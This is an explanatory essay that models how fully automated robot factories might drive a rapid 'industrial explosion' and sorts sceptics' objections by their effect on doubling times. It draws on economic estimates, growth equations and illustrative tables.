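# Slower or Capped: Sorting the Objections to a Robotic Industrial Explosion

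## How robot factories could multiply, and what sceptics dispute

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid, self-feeding growth in physical output, which would begin once machines could build and run more machines. The idea comes from research on advanced AI. If AI systems could do all the work that people do, including controlling robots, then robots and factories could make more robots and factories, and physical output might double in about a year. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years, as Davidson (2021) notes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*.

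Sceptics answer that factories take years to build, machines break down, some parts are scarce, ores get poorer and governments regulate. Few proponents deny any of this, but the two sides disagree about how these obstacles would affect growth. Doubling the time it takes to build a factory slows growth, while running out of a material could stop it.

### The loop, and the worker missing from it

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes machines spread over many factories that make parts for one another and can reproduce only as a group, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Mines and power stations supply metal and electricity. Component plants turn these into motors, gears, batteries and chips, and assembly plants turn the components into robots, machine tools and excavators. The new equipment then builds and runs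 more mines, power stations and plants. Whatever output is left after people's consumption and the replacement of worn machines adds capacity, which yields more output to invest in the next round. Economists call all this equipment and the buildings around it capital.

People already run a version of this loop, but they cannot manufacture workers. If a workshop has ten lathes and ten machinists, ten more lathes add little. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made the same point about whole economies in a June 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He argued that each additional machine is worth less when there are fewer workers per factory and per tool.

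*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a textbook model in which output equals A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, where L is labour, K is capital and A is technology. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, while doubling labour as well doubles output. So a country that keeps building factories for a fixed workforce soon gains little output from each new one, and it makes sense that people consume most of what they produce. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) puts the consumed share in the United States at about four-fifths and adds that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

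Full automation would remove the block, because the loop would produce robots that could do any worker's job in it, so labour would grow along with everything else. Binder gives two reasons to expect that AI able to do every remote job could do physical jobs too. First, remote work such as animation and mechanical engineering already requires spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. Second, people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s and have since used them to perform surgery, which suggests that robots have been limited by their control systems rather than their hardware. No AI system has yet shown this range of skill, so the rest of the argument depends on one being developed.

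### Growth rates and the base equation

A growth rate is the yearly increase in a quantity as a share of its present size. If growth compounds continuously, so that each new machine starts contributing at once, the doubling time in years is about 0.69 divided by the growth rate. A rate of 0.03 (3% a year) gives a doubling time of 23 years, 0.3 gives 2.3 years, and 0.69 gives one year.

Growth can take three shapes:

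- **Exponential.** The growth rate stays constant and every doubling takes equally long. Yearly output might run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16.
- **Faster than exponential.** The growth rate itself rises, as in 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, where output first doubles, then triples, then quadruples.
- **Slower than exponential.** The growth rate falls, as in 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Output never stops rising, but the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third would take four.

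One equation connects these shapes to the machinery:

g = s × a − d

Here g is the growth rate of the capital stock, s is the share of output that the economy reinvests, a is yearly output per unit of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. As long as a is constant, output grows at the same rate as capital.

Suppose an automated economy has 100 units of capital, produces 100 units a year (a = 1), reinvests 80 of them (s = 0.8) and loses 10 to wear (d = 0.1). Its growth rate is 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7, so it doubles in about a year. If its owners reinvest only 40 units, the rate falls to 0.3 and the economy takes 2.3 years to double, more than twice as long, because wear does not fall with investment. Binder's own figures show a slightly smaller slowdown, from a doubling time of roughly a year when the economy reinvests everything to 20 months when it reinvests half. He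 works from tables of several hundred industries, which the equation treats as one, so the two need not agree exactly.

With numbers closer to a present-day economy (s = 0.2, a = 0.4 and d = 0.05), the growth rate is 0.03 and the doubling time is 23 years. If capital doubles while the workforce and technology stay the same, output rises only 1.23-fold by the textbook formula above, so output per unit of capital drops from 0.4 to about 0.25. The growth rate is then 0.2 × 0.25 − 0.05, or about zero, so growth stops after one doubling of capital. Real economies keep growing because their populations keep growing and their technologies keep improving. In the standard models, these outside forces sustain long-run growth.

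In an automated economy, a shortage of workers would not lower a. If nothing else changed s, a or d, growth would be exponential, at a rate set by those three numbers. Davidson and Hadshar likewise conclude that with constant robot technology, and ignoring resource limits, the robot population grows at a constant rate. Better technology would raise that rate, which is how growth could become faster than exponential.

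### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later, and at first move more slowly, than an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. They divide the industrial explosion into three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers. People on a factory floor might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system can watch the work and give advice in real time. The note multiplies three rough gains: a factor of about 2 from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones, about 3 from better-run firms, and about 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs. The product is 12, which the note rounds to a tenfold rise in physical output. This is a one-time gain, since human labour still limits output and the feedback loop has not closed.

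In the second stage, robots and other machines gradually take over physical work, including making robots. Many early machines may be humanoid because today's equipment suits human bodies, but later designs would not need to be. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with present physical technology and plentiful AI labour, the robot population would double in about a year.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger structures. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones, and the note's rough estimate of the limit is based on animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so doubling times of days or weeks might eventually be possible.

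The one-year estimate for the second stage deserves some caution. The note is labelled rough and is not quite consistent. The main text gives "on the order of a year", while the appendix derives the figure by comparing what machines produce with what they cost and arrives at "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. The later stages are even more speculative because they depend on technology that nobody has built.

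### Where robot production stands

The best recent figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of five types the world made in 2025 and how fast yearly production had been growing.

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production (2022–2025 trend) |
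|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |

The humanoid figure is the most striking in the table but the least informative, because it is far easier to go from a few hundred units to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. Most of today's humanoids also cannot do much useful work, and buyers want them mainly for research or marketing. Extending the trend to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids a year, which Denain and Rivière consider much more speculative than their other projections. Production would reach about 500,000 a year after only five more doublings, and that is roughly as many as the world's current supply of precision reducers (the gearboxes in a robot's joints) could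 support.

Quadrupeds are a better guide, because firms buy them for inspection and security work. Robotic arms, which do most of the industrial work, have the slowest growth in the table. The wheeled robots are mostly vacuum cleaners.

Robot prices are falling, as proponents need them to. Binder reports that by August 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla was reportedly aiming at $20,000 for a full-sized one. But neither prices nor production trends measure how quickly robots could build more robots. Robotic arms already help make other robots, yet people still design, staff and manage the factories. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside the question of robots building robots, so their figures describe the starting point and cannot confirm or refute a yearly doubling under full automation.

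### Slower, or stopped?

Economists' forecasts give the sceptics some support. Davidson's full 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) cites a survey in which every expert gave a 90% chance that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. But the survey did not mention advanced AI, so it is weak evidence of what the experts would expect if machines could do all human work.

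The specific objections dispute different parts of the argument. Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, points to slowing progress in science, the approaching end of Moore's law (the long trend towards cheaper and denser computer chips) and technologies that cannot become many times more efficient. These are reasons to doubt that growth would keep accelerating, but they have little bearing on Binder's calculation, which assumes no new technology. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* addresses a more central assumption. The simplest models in which capital alone can drive growth forever assume constant returns, so that doubling capital always doubles output. In the base equation, this means that a never falls.

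Commenters on the discussion forum LessWrong raised two further objections to *The industrial explosion*. One wrote that automated factories still need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar once demand took off. Another observed that a solar-powered factory has to wait until its panels have gathered enough energy to make the next set. That wait sets a minimum doubling time for a given solar technology, but growth at that pace could still be exponential. The first objection might be more serious if materials ran short faster than miners and engineers could find more or replace them.

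No single author seems to be behind the reply that most frictions slow the loop without stopping it. Davidson supplied the mechanism in a 2021 report, arguing that until about 1880 more output led to more people, who produced more ideas and so more output. The loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, but AI systems that substitute for workers could restore it. However, Davidson asked whether growth would exceed 30% a year by 2100. That test does not distinguish a slow doubling time from a hard ceiling, because growth misses the threshold either way.

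In a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman reframed the question as how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce its own equivalent. He then considered how one friction would affect the answer. If a factory has to pay for itself within one year instead of ten, the capital cost of each robot is about ten times higher. Shulman thought that mass production and the removal of human labour costs would offset this, and he estimated a doubling time of less than a year. Whether or not the offset is as large as he supposed, his approach includes the friction in the estimate of the doubling time.

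Erdil and Besiroglu, also in 2023, reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth and objected that many lack quantitative specifics. For instance, critics say that physical limits or scarce inputs will hold growth back, without working out how much growth those limits would still allow. Erdil and Besiroglu also borrow a distinction from growth theory that anticipates the later sorting of frictions. A level effect raises output once, while a growth effect changes how fast output keeps rising. In their model, delays of a few years between investment and new capacity reduce the predicted growth rate only slightly. But they tested growth of 30% a year, and the same delays would matter more in an economy that would otherwise double every year. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

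Shulman had nearly the current version of the reply by the 2024 interview. He said that an automated industrial system would expand "at some regular doubling time", and that a sceptic who accepts the premise should argue about payback times, meaning how long a machine must run before it has produced its own replacement. Someone who believed that robotics and solar power were already close to their limits could argue for a doubling time of one, two or four years. He did not apply this reply to every obstacle, and he expected growth to end when land, energy or the planet's capacity to shed heat ran out. In his August 2026 essay, Binder applies the reply to the slow spread of new technology through the economy, which he thinks would at worst delay the explosion.

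The reply has a weakness that its proponents seldom discuss, which is that frictions can add up even if each one only lengthens the doubling time. If together they stretched the doubling time from one year to twenty, the robot economy would still grow exponentially, but at about 3.5% a year, close to the pace of today's economy.

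## Sorting frictions by where they enter the growth equation

People who say that a friction "slows" or "limits" growth may mean any of six things. The differences show up in the base equation, g = s × a − d, where g is growth, s is the reinvested share of output, a is output per unit of capital, and d is wear.

| Case | Change to the equation | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| One-off delay | None, but growth starts later | Output reaches every level late by the same number of years |
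| Constant-factor slowdown | s or a is lower, or d is higher, by an amount that does not depend on the size of the economy | Every doubling takes longer by the same multiple |
| Recurring lag | New capital starts producing only after a wait, in every round | Growth stays exponential at a lower rate, and a faster economy loses more |
| Growing drag | a falls or d rises as the economy gets larger | Each doubling takes longer than the one before |
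| Ceiling | a falls in step with any further rise in capital, because output cannot rise | Output levels off |
| Loss of acceleration | a stops rising | Growth that was speeding up continues at a constant rate |

Growing drags, ceilings and losses of acceleration change the shape of growth, so they are qualitative limits. Exponential growth remains exponential despite one-off delays, constant-factor slowdowns and recurring lags.

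A small start can cause a one-off delay, just as a late start can. Binder's technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) includes a simple model in which an automated sector reinvests everything it makes, and the ordinary economy adds a fixed share of its own output to it each year. If that share is 13%, total output doubles in about five years. If it is 0.1%, the first doubling takes about twelve. The automated sector's long-run growth rate is the same in both cases, so investing 130 times less delays the first doubling by about seven years but does not slow the later ones.

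Recurring lags resemble constant factors, but they take a larger share off the growth rate of a faster economy. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the effect of investment delays as a constant factor, which is correct for any one economy. By their formula, a typical delay of one year would lower a growth rate of 3% to about 2.9%, but it would take about a third off the growth rate of an economy that would otherwise double every year. The same delay would therefore slow growth more if robots were better, and the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also finds that construction lags matter more at higher growth rates.

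Forethought's note argues that if better technology made robots twice as easy to build, their growth rate would double. Its guess, based on the history of other industries, is that this would take one to five doublings of the number of robots. Vinding points to slowing scientific progress, which would weaken or remove this acceleration.

### Questions that sort a friction

Most frictions can be sorted with five questions, taken in order.

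1. Does the friction act once, or in every round of building? If it acts once, it is a one-off delay.
2. Does it hold back the copying of today's machines, or only the arrival of better ones? If it affects only better machines, it removes acceleration.
3. Does it get worse as the economy gets larger? If not, it is a recurring lag when it imposes a fixed wait, and a constant-factor slowdown otherwise.
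4. If something is running short, can reinvested output make more of it? If so, growth can continue, but there will be a growing drag if each extra unit costs more than the last.
5. If machines cannot make more of it, can another input replace it? A workable substitute usually leaves growth slower but steady, like a constant factor. Without one, the shortage is a ceiling.

Suppose machines can do 19 of every 20 tasks, and the last still needs people. Factories cannot make more people, so the shortage recurs in every round and gets worse as the economy grows. If nothing can replace people in that task, output hits a ceiling. Binder puts the ceiling at about 20 times present output, because workers freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining one. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. When it is below one, as Jones and Tonetti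 assume in their model of automation, total production stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. But the ceiling would last only until the remaining task was automated. Binder expects engineers to have done that by the time production has grown 20-fold, though he offers no calculation to support this.

Oil scarcity would slow growth by a constant factor rather than cap it. According to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, building enough capital for a fourfold larger economy would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Machines cannot make more crude oil, but electricity can replace most of what it does. With factories running around the clock, the calculated growth rate is 0.79 a year on fossil fuels. It falls to 0.50 on nuclear power and 0.45 on solar power with four hours of battery storage, using projected 2030 costs, so doublings would take about 1.6 to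 1.8 times as long. The solar figure is probably too favourable. A commenter on the series objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

A friction can also belong to two cases, as slow construction does by being partly a one-off delay and partly a recurring lag. Today's economy makes too few machines and too little metal for rapid growth, so it would first have to shift towards heavy industry. Slow construction would prolong this one-time shift and also reduce the growth rate afterwards, as the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows.

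Broad labels such as "regulation" don't help sort frictions. A three-year ban on robot factories is a one-off delay, a six-month permit process for each new factory is a recurring lag, and a permanent cap on electricity use could be a ceiling. Someone who objects that regulation will prevent an industrial explosion needs to say which rule they mean.

### If every step takes longer

Dividing every rate in a self-contained growth process by the same number f makes the process take f times as long but doesn't change its path. This is why proponents treat many frictions as mere slowdowns.

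To prove it, let x stand for all the quantities that matter to growth, such as the numbers of robots, factories and mines and the quality of their designs. "Self-contained" means that the rate of change depends only on the present value of x and never on the date:

dx/dt = F(x)

Let X(t) be the path that the economy follows from some starting point. Dividing every rate by f changes the rule to dx/dt = F(x)/f. The path X(t/f) satisfies this new rule because, by the chain rule, its rate of change is (1/f) × F(X(t/f)). It also has the same starting point. As long as F is reasonably smooth, only one path fits a given rule and starting point, so X(t/f) must be the path of the slowed economy. Whatever the original economy reaches in year 10, the slowed one reaches in year 10f.

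The result is standard mathematics. A homework sheet for the University of Toronto's *MAT267* course includes rescaling time as an exercise. LibreTexts' *Special Structure and Solutions of ODEs*, an online textbook chapter, covers the matching result for one-off delays. A self-contained process that starts three years late from the same point follows the original path three years behind.

The proof does not require growth to be exponential. If it is, dividing the rates by three lengthens a one-year doubling time to three years. If growth is faster than exponential, it still accelerates after the slowdown. Suppose successive doublings take 12, 6 and 3 months, and keep halving in length. A threefold slowdown turns these into 36, 18 and 9 months. However many doublings there are, they take less than two years in total without the slowdown and less than six with it. No real economy could go on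 like this forever, but the example shows that slowing growth by a constant factor cannot by itself remove acceleration.

The result depends on two conditions that real frictions often don't meet. First, the friction has to slow every rate equally. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making robots and the computing they need ten times as expensive lowers the growth rate only from 0.56 to 0.33 a year, a 1.7-fold slowdown, because most of the loop costs the same as before. Growth can also slow by more than f if a friction slows construction but machines still wear out as quickly as before.

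Second, nothing outside the process may run on its own schedule. If human scientists improved robots at a steady yearly pace, a threefold slowdown in building would give them more time between doublings, and the economy would take less than three times as long to reach a given size. A wait of fixed length also breaks the condition, because it does not shrink when the economy speeds up, so recurring lags need a separate case.

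### One baseline, several frictions

The cases below are compared using an economy that would double every year without friction. Growing 1,000-fold takes about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024, and growing a million-fold takes about twenty. The figures below are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Friction | Years to grow 1,000-fold | Years to grow a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 |
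| Three-year postponement | 13 | 23 |
| Threefold slowdown | 30 | 60 |
| Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last | about 26 | about 187 |
| Ceiling at 100-fold | never | never |

With the growing drag, the first doubling takes 1 year and each later one takes 20% longer than the one before, so n doublings take (1.2^n − 1)/0.2 years in total. The tenth doubling takes about 5 years and the twentieth about 32.

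At first the growing drag looks milder than the threefold slowdown. An economy facing the growing drag is still ahead after eleven doublings, when output is about 2,000 times its original level, but behind after twelve. Someone who watched only the early years could easily misjudge which friction is more serious. The 20% rate also requires less severe diminishing returns than readers may assume. According to a formula in Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix, and ignoring wear, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if doubling every input that machines can make raised output 1.73-fold instead of twofold.

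The table leaves out recurring lags because they act like a constant factor in a steadily growing economy. It omits the loss of acceleration because its baseline does not accelerate. If the growth rate instead doubled after every three doublings of output, which is within Forethought's range, the economy would grow 1,000-fold in about 5.4 years and a million-fold in about 5.9. Without acceleration, these expansions would take 10 and 20 years. Losing acceleration therefore matters most to forecasts of very large expansions, and the economy would still double every year without it.

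### The horizon

A ceiling matters only if growth reaches it within the forecast period. At one doubling a year, output would reach the 100-fold ceiling in under seven years, so the ceiling would affect a ten-year forecast but not a five-year one.

Erdil and Besiroglu apply this test to real resources. They accept that some shortage must eventually stop growth, and ask whether it would do so soon enough to prevent growth of 30% a year. Built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which they treat as room for roughly a 100-fold expansion. They argue that a limit of this size would still allow explosive growth as long as the economy moved to full automation within 20 years. Twenty years is slightly too long, because a 100-fold expansion over that period works out to 26% a year. For growth to reach 30% a year, the expansion would have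 to take no more than about 17.5 years.

Other estimates put the ceiling much further away. Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the earth could run 10^14 humanoid robots if each used as much power as a human body. That is about a billion times the number manufacturers had built when Forethought's note appeared in 2025, or 30 doublings. The estimates differ partly because Forethought starts from a very small stock of humanoids, while Erdil and Besiroglu start from the whole world economy, which has far less room to multiply.

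A disagreement about computer chips in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion* also depended on the time horizon. Binder argued that chip production is too small a share of physical capital to hold back growth. A commenter replied that extra spending might not be enough to expand such a complex industry quickly, and that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling, if not at the first. After four doublings the economy would be about 16 times larger, so the two positions differ more about later years than about the first few.

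Over a fixed period, a constant factor can lower a forecast as much as a limit can. After 20 years, the threefold slowdown would leave output at about 100 times its original level, the same level as the ceiling in the table. The slowed economy would still be growing at 26% a year, but Erdil and Besiroglu require 30% for explosive growth. They make a similar point about slow automation: a 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years would not count as explosive, even though nothing caps output. Output would double about every six years, which is a sixfold slowdown from a baseline of one doubling a year. Three frictions that each made every doubling take 80% longer would together cause almost that much slowdown.

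## Costs and losses that multiply the doubling time

How much a constant-factor slowdown matters depends on the initial doubling time. Tripling a one-year doubling time would still leave extraordinary growth, but tripling a seven-year one would give 21 years, close to today's pace. The published estimates of the initial doubling time all address Shulman's question of how long the machines would need to produce their own equivalent.

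### Two quick estimates

Forethought's note uses two methods to estimate how long a factory would need to pay for a copy of itself. The first divides the value of the factory's capital by the value the factory adds each year, which is the value of its products minus the cost of the materials it buys. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion a year could pay for a copy of itself in one year, and one that adds $500 million a year would need two years.

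For US manufacturing in 2022, the note gives value added of $2.6 billion and capital of $5.4 billion, but both figures should be in trillions. *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025), from the US national accounts compiled by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), puts manufacturing value added that year at $2,684.5 billion. The capital figure also looks reasonable in trillions. BEA data in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) show that private fixed assets outside housing were worth $33.7 trillion at the end of 2022, so manufacturing would hold about 16% of the total. The error does not affect the ratio of capital to value added, which is two years. The note also prints the formula inverted, as value added divided by capital, but its calculations use the correct order.

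Two years is a payback time rather than a doubling time. New machines can start producing before a full copy of the existing stock is complete, which shortens the doubling time, while wear lengthens it. With a = 0.5 and wear of 10% a year, the base equation gives a growth rate of 0.4 per year and a doubling time of 1.7 years.

Forethought leaves out labour costs, very roughly half the total, but expects running factories day and night to more than make up for them. It then supposes that superhuman management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and concludes that the doubling time would be "roughly 1 year or less". The management gain has the weakest support. Forethought reached it by reducing the sixfold gain it expects from bringing ordinary workers and firms up to the standard of the best.

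The second method divides the cost of a humanoid robot by the yearly value of its work, another ratio that the note prints inverted. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would work three times the hours at twice the average productivity, which makes its work worth six times as much, or $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in five months.

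Five months is too short, as Forethought points out, because factories that must pay for themselves sooner add more to the cost of each robot, an effect Shulman described. If manufacturers now spread the cost of a factory over ten years, a two-year doubling time would raise the factory cost per robot about fivefold. Forethought estimates that a robot would produce six times as much in two years as in five months, which would cover the extra cost, but the correct multiple is 4.8, so two years would roughly break even. Forethought settles on one to two years, then halves this, assuming that human office work is half the cost of a robot and that AI would do it almost for free. It gives this method less weight than the first.

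The two methods agree on about a year, but each relies on a generous final adjustment to get there. The first method is also not fully independent of the more detailed work below, since Forethought credits Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting it.

### From 398 industries to one growth rate

Figures for a single factory or robot leave out its suppliers' capital. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, May 2026) includes that capital by tracing each industry's needs through the whole economy in five steps.

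1. **Materials.** Input-output tables record what every industry buys from every other. Binder uses the 2017 US tables for 398 industries to work out, for example, how many dollars of steel go into a dollar of cars.
2. **Capital.** A second set of figures gives the equipment and buildings that each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. Binder adds public infrastructure such as roads and water systems, which raises the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.
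3. **Wear.** Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and buildings 2–4%, so each industry needs a flow of replacements.
4. **Labour.** Two new industries, robots and computing, replace all the workers. Binder's central case assumes that a $30,000 robot body does the work of about four full-time employees.
5. **Growth.** Binder then looks for the fastest growth rate at which the output of every industry covers all of these needs, with nothing left over for people to consume.

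In symbols, the last step is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x is the list of yearly outputs, one for each industry. The tables A, D and B hold the materials, replacements and capital that each unit of output requires, and g is the growth rate. Output on the left has to equal materials used up, plus worn-out capital replaced, plus new capital.

A made-up economy with two industries shows how this determines g. Each unit of yearly machinery output requires one unit of machines and one of buildings. Each unit of yearly construction output requires two units of machines and no buildings. The example leaves out materials and wear for now. The table shows three ways of dividing production.

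| Yearly output of machinery and construction | Machines needed | Growth in machines | Buildings needed | Growth in buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | 45 | 33% | 15 | 100% |
| 24 and 6 | 36 | 67% | 24 | 25% |
| 20 and 10 | 40 | 50% | 20 | 50% |

In the first row, buildings accumulate while machines are in short supply, so the economy can sustain only 33% growth. In the second, buildings are the bottleneck. The third mix is the best available because both stocks grow by 50% and neither limits the other.

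The best mix has outputs of 20 and 10 and needs capital of 40 and 20, twice the outputs. This multiplier, two, is an eigenvalue, and the growth rate is one divided by it, or 0.5. If all capital wore out at 10% a year, growth would fall to 0.4.

There are too many industries (398) to find the best mix by trial and error, but the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that in exactly one mix every industry produces something and all grow at the same rate. That shared rate is the maximum self-reproduction rate, which economists also call the von Neumann growth rate.

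The example also shows that raising one input requirement slows growth less than proportionally. If construction needed four units of machines instead of two, the best growth rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.39, so doublings would take only 1.28 times as long.

With free labour and factories running their present hours, the real tables give a growth rate of 0.61 a year, or a doubling time of 1.1 years. In Binder's central case, machinery makes up 17% of the output of an economy that could grow this fast, compared with 1% today, and construction makes up almost 20%, compared with 5%. A less detailed calculation for 18 rich countries gives broadly similar rates, after Binder excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems in their data.

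### What the calculation assumes

The main assumption is that machines can do all the work from the start. Binder says this matters most in manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities, since the growing economy has little use for most consumer services. But if one essential task in those industries still needed people, the calculation would no longer describe the economy's growth, however cheap the robots were. Binder also assumes that the economy already has the best mix of industries, although shifting to it from today's mix would take several years.

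Other assumptions make the estimate of growth too low. Binder holds technology at its 2017 level and keeps production methods fixed, even though firms chose those methods when workers were expensive. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he lets the methods change and gets doubling times of four to eight months.

The data also have weaknesses. The BEA publishes capital figures for only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder assumes each of the 398 industries has the same capital per dollar of output as its group. He uses prices in place of physical quantities, although prices would change a great deal in such an economy. He also says AI wrote much of the technical appendices, which he considers less polished than the main text. An Effective Altruism Forum member who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's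 analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because the method calculates what production could do and leaves open whether full automation will arrive.

### Downtime, expensive robots and breakdowns

Binder's results are most useful for comparing frictions, because he changes one assumption at a time. He considers four levels of plant use. At the first, factories run as they do now. At the second, no machines sit idle during existing shifts. At the third, an emergency level as in wartime, all plants are staffed around the clock but still stop for maintenance. The fourth is a theoretical maximum of 168 hours a week without stops. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the third and fourth levels.

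| Plant use | Doubling time with free labour | With central robot and computing costs | With costs ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present operation | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| No idle machines in existing shifts | 0.90 years | 0.97 years | 1.7 years |
| Emergency | about 0.8 years | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
| Nonstop | 0.50 years | 0.55 years | 1.0 years |

Downtime slows growth by a constant factor, because a large economy has no more reason to leave its machines idle than a small one. At central costs, each doubling takes 1.6 times as long at the emergency level of operation as it does with nonstop operation, and 2.25 times as long at the present level.

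These figures assume that machines wear out with age, regardless of how hard they work. That assumption suits buildings and pipelines better than equipment with moving parts. If all wear instead rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would fall relatively little, by about 2.5 percentage points from 79% at the emergency level and by 9 points from 126% with nonstop operation.

Expensive robots also multiply the doubling time. A tenfold rise in robot and computing costs lengthens it 1.7-fold at present plant use, and by nearly the same factor at the other levels of use. Robots and data centres make up only about 2% of the fast-growing economy's output in the central case. In Binder's May table, the tenfold rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years, which is significant by most standards. That doesn't support the claim in his August essay that such an increase would not affect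 the growth rate significantly.

The tenfold case is also less pessimistic than it sounds. It prices a robot body at $300,000, and Binder says humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, when manufacturers make few of them and do a lot of custom engineering. So the central case depends on mass production cutting prices to roughly those of a car. That seems likely, since the parts are similar, but it has to happen before the faster doubling times apply.

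Nobody seems to have published a separate estimate for robot breakdowns, but their effect is easy to bound. If robots were out of order a fifth of the time, the economy would need 1.25 times as many of them, a much smaller increase in cost than the tenfold rise above. Breakdowns that stopped whole factories would slow growth more. In the base equation with a = 1, d = 0.1 and full reinvestment, idling everything a fifth of the time lowers the growth rate from 0.9 to 0.7, so doublings take about 1.3 times as long. If machines instead wore out twice as fast, the growth rate would fall to 0.8 and doublings would take about 1.1 times as long.

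### Low savings

The doubling times so far leave nothing for people to consume. To allow for consumption, Binder uses the Ramsey model, a standard account of how a society would divide its output between present consumption and investment. In this model the growth rate that people choose is

(r − ρ) / θ

where r is the fastest possible growth rate. The symbol ρ stands for impatience, meaning how much people prefer consumption now to the same consumption a year later. The symbol θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Estimates of θ run from about 1 to 2. Higher values of either make people consume more and invest less.

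Binder's illustrative figures fit a θ of about 1.5 and impatience of about 10% a year. With these values, people reinvest between half and three-fifths of what remains after replacing worn-out capital, and each doubling takes 1.7 to 2 times as long. This slowdown is also a constant factor as long as people keep saving the same share.

Binder's summary adds the frictions one at a time. At the emergency level of plant use, the growth rate starts at 0.85 with free labour. Robot and computing costs lower it to 0.79, more expensive mining and energy to 0.70, construction and delivery lags to 0.59, and consumption to 0.32. The headline doubling time ranges from 9 months, with nonstop factories and full reinvestment, to 2.2 years, with emergency operation and consumption. If plants ran their present hours, the same frictions would give a doubling time of three years, outside that range.

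A still more pessimistic case assumes present working hours, tenfold robot costs, and that people consume half of what could be reinvested. The first two assumptions give a growth rate of 0.33, and the third lowers it to about 0.17. The economy would then double in a little over four years, or longer once lags and depletion are included. Sceptics could reasonably defend each of these assumptions, but the economy would still grow more than five times as fast as today's world economy.

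The savings estimate is the easiest to dispute because it depends on people's choices. Binder thinks competition would push savings up, since firms and countries that invested less would soon fall behind. In his example, two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, and after two years the first produces about twice as much as the second. This is a good reason to expect somebody to invest heavily, but it doesn't establish what share of its output the whole world would reinvest.

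### When wear stops growth

All of these frictions leave the shape of growth unchanged, but only up to a point. Wear does not fall along with output or investment, so a friction that cuts a or s by some percentage cuts the growth rate by a larger percentage.

With a = 1, d = 0.1 and full reinvestment, growth starts at 0.9 a year. The table shows what happens when a friction divides output per unit of capital.

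| Output per unit of capital | Growth rate | Doubling time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.9 | 0.8 years | none |
| Halved | 0.4 | 1.7 years | 2.25 times |
| Cut fivefold | 0.1 | 6.9 years | 9 times |
| Cut eightfold | 0.025 | 28 years | 36 times |
| Cut tenfold | 0 | never | growth stops |

When the friction is small, the slowdown is only a little larger than the friction. At a fivefold cut, the slowdown is almost twice as large as the cut. At a tenfold cut, the economy needs everything it makes just to replace what wears out, and any further cut would make it shrink. Growth stops when the cut reaches s × a / d, which is 10 in this example. So "constant factor" is the wrong label for a large enough friction, even one that never gets worse.

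An economy that cannot build equipment faster than it wears out never grows, whereas one that faces a ceiling can grow up to that limit. Growth would be too slow to count as an industrial explosion well before wear stopped it entirely. After the eightfold cut, the automated economy would be growing more slowly than today's.

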